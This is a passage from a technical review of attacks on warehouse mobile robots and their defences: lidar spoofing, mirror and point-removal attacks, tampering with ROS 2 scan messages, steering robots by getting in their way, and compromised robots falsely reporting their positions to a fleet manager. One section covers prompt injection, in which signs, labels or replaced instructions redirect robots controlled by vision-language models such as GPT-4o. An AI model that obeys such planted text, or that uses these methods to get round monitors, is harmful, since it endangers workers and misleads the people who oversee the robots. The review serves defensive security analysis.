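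The abstract of the PULSER study reports localisation drift of 2–5% and map errors of 5–10 metres. The results section shows shifted and warped walls, but does not include the measurements behind those figures or the basis for the percentage. If the drift is a percentage of distance travelled, as is usual, a robot would be 1 to 2.5 metres out after driving 50 metres.

The abstract also describes the changes to the distances as small, but in all four beams listed in the results, a true distance of about 3.2 metres becomes 0.6 or 0.7 metres. That looks more like a false wall than a slight bias. Schaefer and colleagues inserted a false wall in simulation, and the robot planned a route around it, as it would around a false obstacle written directly into the cost map.

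All 225 runs in the study replayed the same recorded data with different settings. They show how strongly each setting distorts a scan, but provide little evidence of how often the attack would succeed in a building where people and forklifts are moving about. The attack also distorted the maps made by two other mapping programs, though one was less severely affected. It still worked reasonably well when the network lost up to about half of its packets, so poor Wi-Fi does not protect a robot from it.

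A warehouse is probably most at risk while its robots are making or updating the map. A site that maps the floor once, checks the map against the building plans and then locks the file should avoid the lasting damage, although a robot could still lose its position during an attack. Schaefer and colleagues did not test this.

### Laser light aimed at the sensor

An attacker can also falsify a scan before it reaches any computer. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) placed a device beside a vehicle's route and aimed laser pulses at the vehicle's lidar, which could not distinguish them from echoes of its own pulses. The device can add false points to the scan or remove real ones. The attacker needs a line of sight to the lidar and must know its model and the vehicle's route, but does not need access to the network.

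Falsifying part of a scan often achieves little, because scan matching already has to cope with blocked views. Nagata and colleagues therefore developed a score for how vulnerable each place on a route is. In a corridor with two smooth parallel walls, the walls fix the robot's sideways position well, but only a few features, such as a door frame, fix its position along the corridor. The cost C has the shape of a long, narrow valley, and a small disturbance can move its lowest point a long way. The score is high where the features that fix the position in its least certain direction all lie within a narrow angle, because a single device can falsify most of them.

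In simulation, two of the three localisation programs had an average error below half a metre until the score passed a threshold. Above it, their average errors ranged from 1.8 to 4.1 metres. Nagata and colleagues suggest that robot developers use the score to assess their own sites. A long aisle with flat pallet faces on both sides seems worth checking first, although the study did not score a warehouse.

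They then attacked a real ground vehicle outdoors, from up to 50 metres away.

| Localisation program | Error with false points added | Error with real points removed |
|---|---|---|
| First program without a stored map | 4.8 m | 8.4 m |
| Second program without a stored map | 4.1 m | 6.1 m |
| Program with a stored map | 2.8 m | 4.2 m |

The abstract gives errors above 4.2 metres for all three programs, but this is true only of the attack that removes points. Adding false points generally did more harm than removing points in simulation, but less on the real vehicle, because the equipment could place false points in only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers. The program with a stored map had the smallest error under both attacks, but one vehicle on one course is weak evidence that stored maps help. Even an error of 2.8 metres is about the width of a pallet bay, so it could make a warehouse robot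 stop at the wrong bay.

SLAMSpoof was less relevant to warehouses because it worked best in open places with few features and targeted a vehicle that located itself by lidar alone. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) addressed both limitations. It uses a moving false wall, which keeps pulling the scan match away from the true position even when there are plenty of real features nearby. In simulations based on recordings from a university campus, the moving wall caused a position error of at least 3 metres, the threshold for a successful attack, in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall.

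They also used a real laser indoors, on a sensor rig built to resemble a mobile robot, and succeeded nearly 100% of the time against three localisation programs, two of which combine the lidar with a motion sensor. This experiment is the closest of these to an AMR in a warehouse. But the success rate comes from processing each recording 100 times with different random starting values, not from 100 separate attacks. They also measured only errors in the estimated position. No robot steered by the false estimate, so the experiment does not show how far one would have strayed before something stopped it.

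### Newer lidars, and a way around their protection

Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or mark each pulse with a "fingerprint" and reject light that lacks it, which makes false points much harder to add. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) got around these defenses with a mirror, which returns the lidar's own pulses, fingerprint included, so the sensor accepts them.

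The researchers moved a full-length mirror beside the outdoor route of an electric wheelchair that carried a lidar with fingerprinting. The average position error was between 3.5 and 6.0 metres, depending on the localisation program. In their simulations, false points from reflections caused almost all of the error. Blocking the lidar's view with the mirror added only a few centimetres in most cases.

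The effect weakened with distance, and careful placement lost most of its advantage once the mirror was more than 3 metres from the route. This restricts the attack more on a road than in a warehouse aisle, where almost everything is within 3 metres of the robot. However, a person moving a full-length mirror in an aisle would be hard to overlook.

### Hiding a real obstacle

A false box delays a robot, but a robot that fails to detect a person may drive into them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, links removing real objects from sensor data to collisions, and attacking lidar localisation to drift. It also lists stricter conditions for removing objects than for adding false ones, because the attack has to be more continuous and the target has to be close.

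In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) removed real readings from the scan of a lidar made for road vehicles. Such a lidar normally keeps only the strongest echo from each direction, and the software discards readings from very close to the sensor because these are often reflections from the vehicle itself. If a false echo is stronger than the real one and appears to come from inside that zone, it replaces the real echo. The software then deletes the false echo, leaving no reading in that direction.

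In an outdoor test, a pedestrian walking 4 metres in front of a stationary car disappeared completely from the scan. The researchers also put the lidar on a robot vacuum cleaner moving at 0.1 metres per second and on a car driving at about 5 kilometres per hour. They removed at least 90% of the obstacle's points with a success rate of 95.9% on the robot and 92.7% on the car. In a driving simulator, where they assumed perfect removal, the car hit the obstacle.

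Removing lidar points can hide pedestrians even from software that also uses a camera. One such program detected 80% of the pedestrians in a set of road recordings, but 4% after Cao and colleagues removed lidar points across an angle of only 4 degrees. A second sensor offers little protection if the software still needs the first to confirm a detection. Letting either sensor stop the robot when it detects a person would be safer, but would also cause more unnecessary stops.

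Newer lidars may not stop attackers from hiding real objects either. Bell reports in a University of California article that researchers could not add false points of their choice to next-generation lidars but could still hide five real cars from them. Nagata and colleagues nevertheless regard pulse fingerprints as promising against both kinds of attack, so operators should probably ask for test results for the sensor they intend to buy.

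Low speed changes the problem in a warehouse. A vehicle needs at least

d = v² / (2a)

to stop, where v is its speed and a its braking rate. At 32 kilometres per hour, the top speed in the simulation, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 7.9 metres. An AMR that travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.1 metres. An attacker would have to keep the person hidden until the AMR was about a metre away, where the safety-rated scanner should also detect them.

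An attack that removes points leaves an empty wedge in the scan. Cao and colleagues wrote a check that raises an alarm at any gap wider than 1 degree. It caught all 611 attacked scans that they had recorded with their own lidar and raised no false alarms on 75 normal ones. It also raised no alarm on 99.98% of about 7,480 normal road scenes. Indoors, an open dock door or a surface that reflects little light might leave a similar gap, so a warehouse would have to measure the false alarm rate again. The check also misses attacks that fill the gap with false points.

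### Are safety-rated scanners vulnerable too?

No one appears to have published a demonstration of a laser spoofing, removal or mirror attack on a safety-rated scanner. These scanners also measure distance with laser light, so they may also be vulnerable and need to be tested. In its guidance, DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance association, tells users to add the supplementary safety distances that the manufacturer specifies to account for measurement errors from causes such as reflectivity, temperature and ageing. Those distances allow for slightly wrong readings, but would presumably do little if an attacker removed a person from the scan altogether.

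Altering scans on the network should not affect the scanner's independent stop. The manufacturer SICK has disclosed network flaws in its safety scanners that affect their availability. SICK (2022) describes a denial-of-service flaw, and SICK (2026) warns of another that can put certain models into a safe error state until someone restarts them. Such flaws could halt a robot, but the advisories do not describe a way to hide a person from the scanner. Ordinary lidars may have a similar weakness. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) explains how electromagnetic interference with a lidar's internal components might trigger its fault protection and shut it down.

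A false position could still weaken the protection indirectly. Some robots shrink their protective zone when they dock, because they have to drive close to equipment. If a robot did this based on its estimated position alone, an attacker who falsified the position might make the zone shrink in an open aisle. None of these studies tested this attack, but an engineer can rule it out by requiring a separate signal, such as a physical marker at the dock, before the zone changes.

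### Signed messages

ROS 2 has security functions that should stop PULSER. They check each program's identity, limit which topics it may use, and encrypt or sign its messages. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so the mapping program could reject a scan from anyone else.

When Schaefer and colleagues turned these functions on, the delay between messages rose by a factor of up to 91.7, and total traffic fell 94%, from 377.5 to 23.5 messages per second. The scans arrived too late for the software to accept them, so mapping failed. The researchers therefore never tested the attack against a working secured robot, and their result does not show how well the security would have resisted it.

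Other measurements suggest that the slowdown is usually smaller, though still considerable. *Design and Benchmarking of the Data Distribution Service* (2026), which concerns farm machinery, reports a 77% drop in throughput and cites an earlier ROS 2 test with larger messages in which encryption reduced it by 60.1%. The TurtleBot3 carried a small computer with 1 gigabyte of memory, which may explain part of the difference. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) attributes much of the extra delay to a fixed overhead for each message, which matters less as messages get larger.

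An operator may not need to protect every message equally. A lidar that produces 10 scans per second accounts for less than 3% of the 377.5 messages per second on the unsecured test robot. Signing the scans, position estimates and motion commands without encrypting them would prevent forgery, although an eavesdropper could still read them. Signing also reduced throughput substantially in the farm machinery study. The only reliable way to know whether a robot can handle the load is to measure its delays with security on before it goes into service.

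Partly enabled security may not prevent the attack. Schaefer and colleagues expect it to remain possible under several settings, including one that lets unauthenticated programs join the network. Operators can also use an encrypted tunnel, or VPN, but *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* warns of the combined delay when a VPN and DDS security are used together.

Keeping the scans off the wireless network may be simpler for an AMR that plans its own route. The lidar and the mapping program are on the same vehicle, and Lee and colleagues note that programs on one computer can exchange data through shared memory. If raw scans never leave the robot, a device elsewhere on the Wi-Fi has no scan traffic to alter. Sites that process scans on a central computer do not have this option.

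A digital signature identifies the sender of a scan but does not verify the distances in it. An attacker using laser light or mirrors falsifies the scan before the robot can sign it. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes malware inside the lidar that an attacker activates remotely with a modulated signal. A robot with an infected lidar would put a valid signature on false data.

### Checking the scans against the robot's motion

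Wheels and motion sensors do not depend on light, so a false scan leaves their readings unchanged. ISD-SLAM, the defence that Nagata and colleagues propose in *D-SLAMSpoof*, compares the motion that scan matching reports with the motion that these sensors measure. It calculates

D = w_ori · E_orientation + w_speed · E_speed

E_orientation and E_speed measure the disagreement in direction and speed, and the two weights set how much each counts. If D exceeds a threshold, the robot stops using the scans for localisation and relies on its motion sensors. When the attack ends, it restarts scan matching from the position it estimated during the attack.

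In simulation, the detector caught 97% of the errors caused by spoofing (recall), and 96% of its alarms were correct (precision). The researchers tuned it on one course and tested it on others. They attacked a real sensor rig but did not test the defence on it.

The precision would probably be much lower in a warehouse, because attacks there are rare. If attacks took up a fifth of the time in the simulation, the published figures would imply a false alarm in about 1% of the checks made without an attack. At that rate, a robot that ran the check once a second would raise about 36 false alarms an hour. An operator could require several alarms in a row before the robot reacts, but the robot would then follow the false scans for longer.

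Relying on motion sensors also works only for a short time. If a robot's wheel measurements are off by 2% of the distance travelled, a clearance of 30 centimetres can be used up in 15 metres. ISD-SLAM assumes a constant speed to bridge the gap before scan matching restarts, so if the robot braked or turned during that gap, scan matching would presumably restart from the wrong position. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are difficult to set for an unfamiliar course. This should be less of a problem in a warehouse, where robots drive the same aisles every day.

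A slow attack is harder to detect. In the earlier aisle example, shortening every distance to the end wall by 2% makes the robot appear to move 2% slower than its wheels indicate, and worn tyres or a heavy load could cause a similar difference. Schaefer and colleagues argue that checks against wheel measurements do not stop PULSER, because each altered scan remains consistent with the expected motion. They give reasons but no detection rates. They also name cross-checks between sensors as a promising defence.

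Fixed reference points, such as floor codes whose exact locations are in the map, could help because a robot passing one can compare the code's location with its own position estimate. This would immediately reveal the 18-centimetre error in the aisle example, even if the error had built up too slowly for a speed check to detect. Codes at aisle entrances and docks would also limit how far a robot could travel with a false position. An attacker on the warehouse floor could cover or move the codes, so the robot should slow down when an expected code is missing.

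### Checking when scans arrive, and from whom

A lidar sends scans at regular intervals, so a sudden change in their number or timing can reveal an attack. When Schaefer and colleagues flooded the robot with false scans, the mapping program issued repeated warnings about dropped data, and network traffic rose noticeably. A more careful attacker can keep the altered scans within the sensor's normal timing and range of values, as PULSER does. Stricter limits would catch more attacks but would also reject genuine scans whenever the Wi-Fi was congested.

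Counting the senders may be more useful than checking the timing of scans, and it needs no estimate of normal timing. A robot with one lidar should have one source of scans, so a second sender on the same topic would be a clear reason for an alarm. Lee and colleagues explain that DDS gives every sender its own identifier. Without authentication, however, an attacker might be able to copy the genuine sender's identifier. Neither check would detect an attack with a laser or a mirror, because the false scans then come from the robot's own lidar, on schedule.

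## Interference by people and objects on the warehouse floor

A person on the warehouse floor can interfere with a robot by standing in its way, leaving a pallet in an aisle or breaking the robot, and needs no login or laser equipment. In *Identifying the Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of the Future*, Rodríguez García, Betts and Ponce (2025) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked people in the industry what could disrupt a highly automated warehouse. They held 30 interviews and three focus groups, visited five sites and reviewed more than 200 articles. They identified 26 vulnerabilities and linked them to five kinds of disruption: cyberattacks, technology failures, power and network outages, accidents between people and machines, and sabotage.

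### What people in the industry fear

The study's example of a worker sabotaging a robot comes from a former software director at an automation supplier, who warned that "an employee can break a robot as an excuse to avoid working". The director described a possibility, and gave no site, date or frequency. Companies in the study agreed that employees who lack training tend to bypass procedures to fix a problem quickly, which can also damage equipment. A cracked sensor recorded in a maintenance log might therefore have either cause.

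Some experts said that an unauthorised person could easily get into a warehouse. A cybersecurity executive at a logistics company called physical security the biggest risk, because an intruder can have the greatest impact with the least effort. Someone inside the building can also reach exposed connections to the software and the network. High staff turnover probably makes intruders harder to spot, since workers who stay for only a few months may not be able to tell a stranger from a new colleague.

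A former engineer at an AMR supplier instead considered the biggest weakness of AMRs to be mislocalisation or poor navigation, which sends a robot to the wrong place or into a collision. Rodríguez García and colleagues discuss this alongside wet floors and extreme temperatures, so the remark seems to concern faults more than attacks. It still matters for security because, if robots regularly lose their position by accident, staff may mistake a falsified laser scan for another fault.

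Interviews like these can show what experienced people consider plausible, but not how often interference happens or which risk is largest. The cybersecurity executive and the AMR engineer disagreed about the biggest risk, and other interviewees thought the most critical weaknesses were in networks and business software. The job titles in the study belong to executives, managers, engineers and consultants, so its explanation of why a worker might break a robot comes from management's side. The researchers took notes but made no recordings, withheld all names, and systematically coded only the first 20 interviews, so outsiders cannot check the accounts.

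The robot incidents that the study describes in detail were accidents. In one, three robots collided at a warehouse run by the online grocer Ocado and caused a fire. The automation was down for several days, and Ocado cancelled about 300,000 orders. A saboteur who caused a similar collision might do similar damage, although AMRs on an open floor have more room than Ocado's robots, which run millimetres apart on a storage grid.

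The study does not name a warehouse where a worker or intruder deliberately obstructed a robot. Published cases would probably understate how often this happens, because a company has little reason to publicise a blocked aisle and may never learn that someone blocked it on purpose.

### Steering a robot by getting in its way

Blocking a robot delays or stops it. Steering it to a chosen place is harder, but *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019) describes how an attacker could do this by exploiting the way the robot avoids obstacles, without access to its software or network.

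One common avoidance method treats the goal as pulling the robot and each obstacle as pushing it away. The strength of the push is

k · (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀) / ρ²

where ρ is the distance to the obstacle, ρ₀ is the range within which the robot reacts, and k is a constant. Beyond ρ₀ there is no push. If a robot reacts within 2 metres, an obstacle half a metre away pushes it 12 times as hard as one at 1 metre. Anyone who can choose where to stand therefore has some control over both the direction and the sharpness of the robot's swerve.

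In the study, the attacker is a second robot that poses as an obstacle. It approaches its target several times and records how the target reacts. Between these encounters the target drives straight towards its goal, so its path also reveals its destination. The attacker uses these observations to build a model that predicts the target's next move. It then repeatedly moves to the position that should bring the target closer to a trap, such as a hole, a cage or an area without radio contact.

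In simulation, an attacker that kept moving brought a robot to a trap in 89 steps, over a path of 5.5 metres. A second attacker stood still whenever the robot's own swerve was already taking it in the direction the attacker wanted. This took 169 steps and a path of 6.6 metres, but the attacker moved in only 20 of those steps. With a more distant trap, it moved in 78 of 509 steps. An attacker that mostly stands still would be harder to tell from an ordinary obstacle.

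The journal version, *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance* (Li et al., 2023), added tests with real robots. The robots were 17.5 centimetres wide and operated in a 5-by-3-metre laboratory space with two other obstacles. After 200 observations, the attacker had estimated the target's destination to within about 8 centimetres. It then drove the target into a trap about 2 metres from that destination. The version of the attacker that stands still when it can moved more often than in simulation, in 507 of 1,164 steps. The paper describes one run of each version in detail and gives no success rate.

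These tests gave the attacker several advantages. It could move twice as fast as its target, ceiling cameras measured both robots' positions, and the theory assumes that the target cannot detect the attack. To have the same speed advantage over an AMR travelling at 1.5 metres per second, a person would have to run at 3 metres per second, and colleagues would notice someone running around a robot. A simulated attacker that simply kept forcing the robot to one side could not keep control of it.

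The safety-rated scanner would make it even harder for an attacker to steer the robot. The robot would stop if the attacker entered the protective zone, and the push is weaker outside it.

Warehouse racks may allow a much simpler version. A person who stands at the entrance to one aisle, or leaves a pallet there, could make an AMR choose another aisle. This would work only on robots that look for another route, but the person would not need to learn how they swerve. Li and colleagues did not test this.

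*White-Box and Black-Box Adversarial Attacks to Obstacle Avoidance in Mobile Robots* (Rano and Christensen, 2023) starts from the finding that AI models can be vulnerable to small, carefully chosen changes. *AVOCADO* (2024) presents an avoidance method that copes with people who refuse to give way. Its developers tested it on three small research robots with 19 pedestrians, some of whom left all the avoiding to the robots. The test did not cover people deliberately steering the robots, but it points to a difficult trade-off, because a robot that always gives way is less likely to hit anyone but probably also gives an attacker more control.

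Li and colleagues leave defences to later work. A fleet manager could raise an alarm when a robot strays too far from its planned route. In the laboratory layout, the trap was about 1.2 metres from the straight line to the goal, so an alarm set at half a metre would have gone off before the robot reached it. On a busy floor, that alarm would also go off whenever a robot drove around a pallet. An alarm for deviations that keep growing after the robot has passed the obstacle would be more useful.

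### Signs and notes that a robot can read

A robot that plans with lidar and a cost map treats a printed sign only as an object to avoid. Some newer robots decide what to do next using a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text and produces text. Someone can influence such a robot by writing a sign that the model treats as an instruction, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection.

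In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed misleading signs for several such systems. In simulation, the signs succeeded in up to 95.5% of attempts against a program that tracks objects from a drone, 81.8% against a driving program and 72.8% against a program that chooses where a drone lands. On a real robotic vehicle, the best success rate was at least 87%. The attacker needs to put a sign in front of the camera, know the robot's task and standing instructions, and query the model beforehand. In one example, the driving program still stopped for pedestrians when a sign told it to proceed, and proceeded only after the researchers changed the sign's appearance.

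The text does not have to be on a large sign. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examines notes left where a robot arm's camera will see them. The closest equivalent in a warehouse may be a label on a carton, which would not attract attention. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) also considers notices and labels, but the researchers fed the text directly to the language model. They describe their success rates as an upper bound, since a real camera system would sometimes misread the text. According to the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), researchers have tested some attacks on such robots only in simulation and others on real robots too.

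Making the robot ignore all text in its surroundings as a defence would also make it ignore genuine warnings. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) demonstrates this problem with a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When a user asked it to put a toy rabbit in a box, the arm ignored a handwritten note that the paint was still wet. In another test, it refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". The researchers added a filter that judges whether text is relevant to the task, and the arm then responded correctly in both cases. A warehouse robot would similarly need to distinguish a real wet-floor sign from one that someone has put out to close an aisle. That may be harder, because the false sign is also relevant to the task.

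### Checking the model's commands

In *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested a defence on a mobile robot controlled by GPT-4o. At each step the model received a camera image, a lidar image and a written instruction, and output a command to move, turn or stop. The attacker replaced some of the written instructions and used no physical signs. Some replacements were openly harmful, such as an order to drive until the robot crashed. Others sounded reasonable but worked against the task, such as telling the robot to change course when it saw the object it was looking for.

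The defence warns the model that instructions may come from an attacker and reminds it of its previous commands and their results. It also checks every move against the lidar before the robot carries it out. A move of length d is allowed only if

l(θ) − |d| ≥ s

for every direction θ within a set angle of straight ahead, where l(θ) is the lidar distance in that direction and s is the clearance to maintain. If the nearest object ahead is 2 metres away and the clearance is half a metre, the robot can move at most 1.5 metres. When a command fails the check, the model gets up to three more attempts before the mission ends.

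Zhang and colleagues gave each completed mission a score of 1 and each mission that ran out of time a score of at most 0.6. Even without an attack, the undefended robot was not very reliable, averaging 0.50 in simulation. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the defence, then with it.

| Attack | Attacks detected, simulation | Mission score, simulation | Mission score, laboratory robot |
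|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful instructions | 24.5%, 30.1% | 0.22, 0.50 | 0.36, 0.50 |
| Plausible but misleading instructions | 0%, 32.2% | 0.13, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.32 |

Even with the defence, the model missed about seven in ten attacks of either kind, but the mission score recovered fully from the openly harmful instructions. This suggests that the lidar check and the record of earlier commands contributed more to the recovery than the model's ability to recognise an attack, although the table does not separate their effects. The score recovered much less from the misleading instructions, possibly because the lidar check can reject an order to hit a wall but not an order to go the wrong way down a clear aisle. An attacker may also be able to use the check to stop the robot, because the mission ends if the model keeps proposing unsafe moves.

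The abstract reports improvements of 30.8% and up to 325%, but these figures average relative changes in different kinds of measures. In one simulated environment, detection rose from 2% to 44%, a relative gain of 2,100%. The individual results are more useful to an operator. The laboratory test used foam blocks as obstacles and one fixed layout, and Zhang and colleagues warn that other models may behave very differently. Models newer than GPT-4o may detect more attacks, but this experiment cannot show whether they do.

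None of these experiments used a commercial warehouse robot, and it is unclear how many such robots use language models. The laboratory robot took about 6.4 seconds to get each answer from its model, and an AMR moving at 1.5 metres per second covers nearly 10 metres in that time. A warehouse would therefore be more likely to use a model this slow to assign jobs or interpret unusual situations than to steer. An operator can ask the supplier whether text from a camera, a label or an order reaches a language model, and what that model can change. If it can change a destination, the fleet manager should check the new destination against the original job, because a collision check will not catch a wrong destination.

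### Access control, cameras and staff

Access controls such as locked dock doors, badges and escorts for visitors keep most outsiders away from the robots and network sockets, but do little against employees and contractors. Where AMRs share the floor with people, a site can still restrict access to the places where interference does the most harm, such as charging areas, network cabinets and single-lane junctions.

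Badge access also has to be updated as staff change. Rodríguez García and colleagues describe warehouses with high turnover and large seasonal swings in staffing, where a company has to hire quickly and still give each worker the right level of access. The cybersecurity executive of one logistics company called for balancing the two. Removing access on a worker's last day is just as important, and easy to forget in a busy season.

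Cameras can show who left a pallet in an aisle and help a supervisor distinguish carelessness from sabotage, but they rarely prevent an obstruction unless someone is watching. They also record everyone else. Rodríguez García and colleagues note that cameras on AMRs may capture sensitive images of employees, and that some suppliers may store operational images. Workers who feel watched may resent the robots more, which would make interference more likely. It seems sensible to agree in advance on who can view the images, for what purpose and for how long.

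Consulting workers addresses motives for interference that locks and cameras do not. A director of automation at a logistics company told the MIT researchers that automation "won't work" without a cultural shift, and participants agreed that resistance leads people to misuse or avoid the machines. Workers may have good reasons for resisting. The MIT study cites an analysis of Amazon warehouses that found higher injury rates where there was more automation. Workers also know where robots get in the way, and moving a robot's waiting point may remove the reason for pushing it aside.

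Managers can also move workers to a manual task at the same pay when a robot breaks down, because some people will be tempted to cause a breakdown if it gives them an unplanned rest. This requires a manual task to be available. MIT's *Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of The Future* likewise recommends manual fallback options, along with continuous staff training. Such training is difficult in practice. One expert said that sites rehearse for failures only once a year because they cannot stop work, and that many workers leave before the next rehearsal.

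### When a blocked robot should alert someone

Alerting staff at every obstruction would waste their time, since most people and forklifts move on within seconds, but a robot that never alerts them can stand in an aisle for an hour. How long the robot should wait before alerting staff depends on how much staff time an alert takes, and a simple rule for choosing the wait works even if nobody can predict how long an obstruction will last.

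Suppose that sending a person to clear an obstruction counts as a loss equal to c seconds of robot delay, and that the person clears it at once. The robot waits c seconds before sending an alert. If the obstruction clears sooner, the robot loses only the time it was blocked, which is the smallest possible loss. Otherwise, the total loss is 2c, whereas an immediate alert would have limited it to c. With c at 60 seconds, the worst case is 120 seconds instead of 60. The loss is therefore never more than twice the minimum, even if an attacker chooses how long the obstruction lasts. In a real warehouse, the person needs time to arrive, and a robot at a busy junction should send the alert earlier because it is holding up others.

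An attacker who learns of the 60-second limit can step aside after 55 seconds and then block the next robot. The fleet manager should also add up the delays at each location across all robots. Ten 55-second obstructions in the same aisle add up to more than nine minutes, even though none triggers an alert. The totals would also help the operator find badly placed pallets and awkward crossings, which are probably more common than sabotage.

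Whoever responds to an alert should record whether they found an object, a person or nothing. If a carton keeps reappearing in the same place, someone should talk to the people who work there. If the aisle is empty but the robot still reports an obstacle, the cause may be a sensor fault or a false obstacle in its data, and someone should check the robot before it goes back to work.

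## A compromised robot that lies about its position

A compromised robot, whose software an attacker controls, may send falsified reports to the fleet manager, unlike a robot that someone has only blocked or misled. It can drive into an area closed to robots while reporting that it is on its planned route.

The fleet manager may have no source for a robot's position other than the robot itself. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) describes a real demonstration fleet for warehouse work, in which each robot works out its own position, carries out the moves that a server sends and reports when it has finished them. The server has no independent way to locate the robots. If a robot confirmed a move it had not made, the server would presumably send the next one. The attacker would not need to invent a convincing position, because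 the server's instructions already contain the one to report. The ceiling cameras in the Volvo factory would make this lie much harder, since they locate the robots without relying on the robots' own reports.

### An attacker who moves only when certain

*HOLA Robots* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) models this attack on a grid. At each time step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. A central planner, which in a warehouse would be the fleet manager, plans every robot's route so that no two robots share a cell or swap cells. Some cells are forbidden, perhaps because a person is walking there.

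The attacker controls a robot's software, for instance through a security flaw, and wants to send the robot into a forbidden cell and back to its route unnoticed. The attacker also sees whatever part of the plan the fleet manager has sent out, including other robots' routes. If the fleet manager checks only each robot's own reports, the detour stays hidden as long as the robot does not hit another robot or occupy a cell that another robot needs.

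Wardega and colleagues consider a stealthy attacker, who takes the robot off its route only when certain it can reach the forbidden cell and return undetected, and a bold attacker, who tries even when the outcome is uncertain. An attacker who hopes to use the robot for months has good reason to be stealthy, but one who wants to hurt a person or wreck equipment today does not.

### Robots that report one another

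The first defence, called co-observation, uses the sensors that robots already carry for collision avoidance. Each robot adds to its report which other robots it can see and where it saw them. The fleet manager knows the plan, so it can calculate in advance which robots should see each other and when. It raises an alarm if a robot fails to make a planned move, does not report a robot that should be nearby, or reports one that should be somewhere else. A fleet manager that reserves cells in a shared timetable, as in the simulation by Bin Khalid and Min, already has the information for this calculation.

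A made-up example with three robots shows how a robot's lie about its position can be exposed when other robots don't see it there. Robot A has been told to wait at column 4, row 2. The cell two rows above it, (4, 4), is forbidden because someone is working there. Robots B and C drive past along row 1, one behind the other. Each robot can see only the four cells next to its own.

| Step | A, as planned and reported | A, in reality | B | C |
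|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (4, 2) | (4, 3) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (4, 4), forbidden | (4, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (4, 2) | (4, 3) | (5, 1) | (4, 1) |
| 4 | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | (6, 1) | (5, 1) |

A's own reports match the plan at every step. At step 2, however, B is directly below A's waiting place and should see A, but it reports seeing only C. At step 3, C reaches the same cell and does not see A either. The attacker knows B's and C's routes, so A can report seeing both, but their reports contradict A's.

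The alarm comes at step 2, when A is already in the forbidden cell with the person, so co-observation does not replace the safety-rated scanner. The fleet manager also has to stop A without relying on A's software, which may ignore the command. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes small hardware additions that limit how long a compromised robot can keep interacting with the others. The fleet manager could also close off the area around the robot.

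### Releasing the plan a few steps at a time

Suppose instead that B and C turn back after step 1. No robot passes A, so A's detour goes unnoticed. An attacker who has seen the whole plan knows this at step 0 and can send A into the forbidden cell. If the fleet manager has released only step 1, then as far as the attacker knows, B might still drive on to the cell below A, so a stealthy attacker keeps A where it is.

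This is the second defence, which Wardega and colleagues call horizon-limiting announcements. The fleet manager plans the full routes as usual but sends out only as many steps as it safely can. A release is safe if

for every forbidden detour x̃, there is a plan y ≽ α(t) with β(y) ≠ β(x̃)

Here α(t) is the part of the plan released by time t, y ≽ α(t) means that y is a complete plan beginning with that part, and β is the reports of all the robots except the compromised one. In words, for any detour the attacker might choose, at least one plan that is still possible would expose it.

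Wardega and colleagues prove that if every release meets this condition, a stealthy attacker never leaves the route. Such an attacker leaves only if the detour would go unnoticed under every plan that is still possible, and the condition ensures that at least one of those plans would expose it. The fleet manager does not have to carry out that plan, because the possibility is enough to deter the attacker. The guarantee therefore depends on deterrence and does not extend to a bold attacker.

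Listing every possible plan would take far too long, so the fleet manager uses a cautious shortcut, treating each robot in turn as the suspect. It assumes that the other robots follow their released steps and could then be in any cell within reach. It finds the first moment another robot might see the suspect, then searches for a forbidden detour that would go unnoticed until then. If it finds one, it releases fewer steps and checks again. A second theorem shows that any release that passes this check is safe, although the check may reject some safe releases.

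A patient attacker might still reach a forbidden cell. In the example, with one step released at a time, A can move to (4, 3) at step 1 without risk, because it can return before B arrives. If the next release shows B turning back, A can continue to the forbidden cell. The theorem does not seem to rule this out, since it assumes that the attacker is certain of the whole detour before leaving the route. Warehouse routes also repeat, so an attacker who has recorded a robot's traffic for weeks could often guess the steps the fleet manager is holding back.

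### How many detours the fleet manager missed

Wardega and colleagues tested both defences in simulation, on 100 grids of 32 by 32 cells with about 200 obstacles and between 10 and 100 robots. The obstacles in this "warehouse" benchmark were placed at random and did not form aisles. With self-reports alone and the whole plan released, the fleet manager missed essentially every forbidden detour by the bold attacker. With both defences, it missed 22% when there were 100 robots, and more when there were fewer, because they passed one another less often. With 100 robots, there was one for every eight free cells, which is probably more crowded than most floors where AMRs work among people.

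Separate tests show what each defence contributes against the bold attacker.

| Steps released at a time | Detours missed without co-observation | Detours missed with co-observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16% |
| More than 25 | up to about 94% | up to about 64% |

Releasing fewer steps does little by itself because the fleet manager still has hardly any evidence to check. Co-observation alone misses most detours if the attacker can see far ahead and avoid the other robots. An existing release method, designed to handle delays rather than attackers, revealed about 13 steps on average, and the fleet manager missed about 37% of detours.

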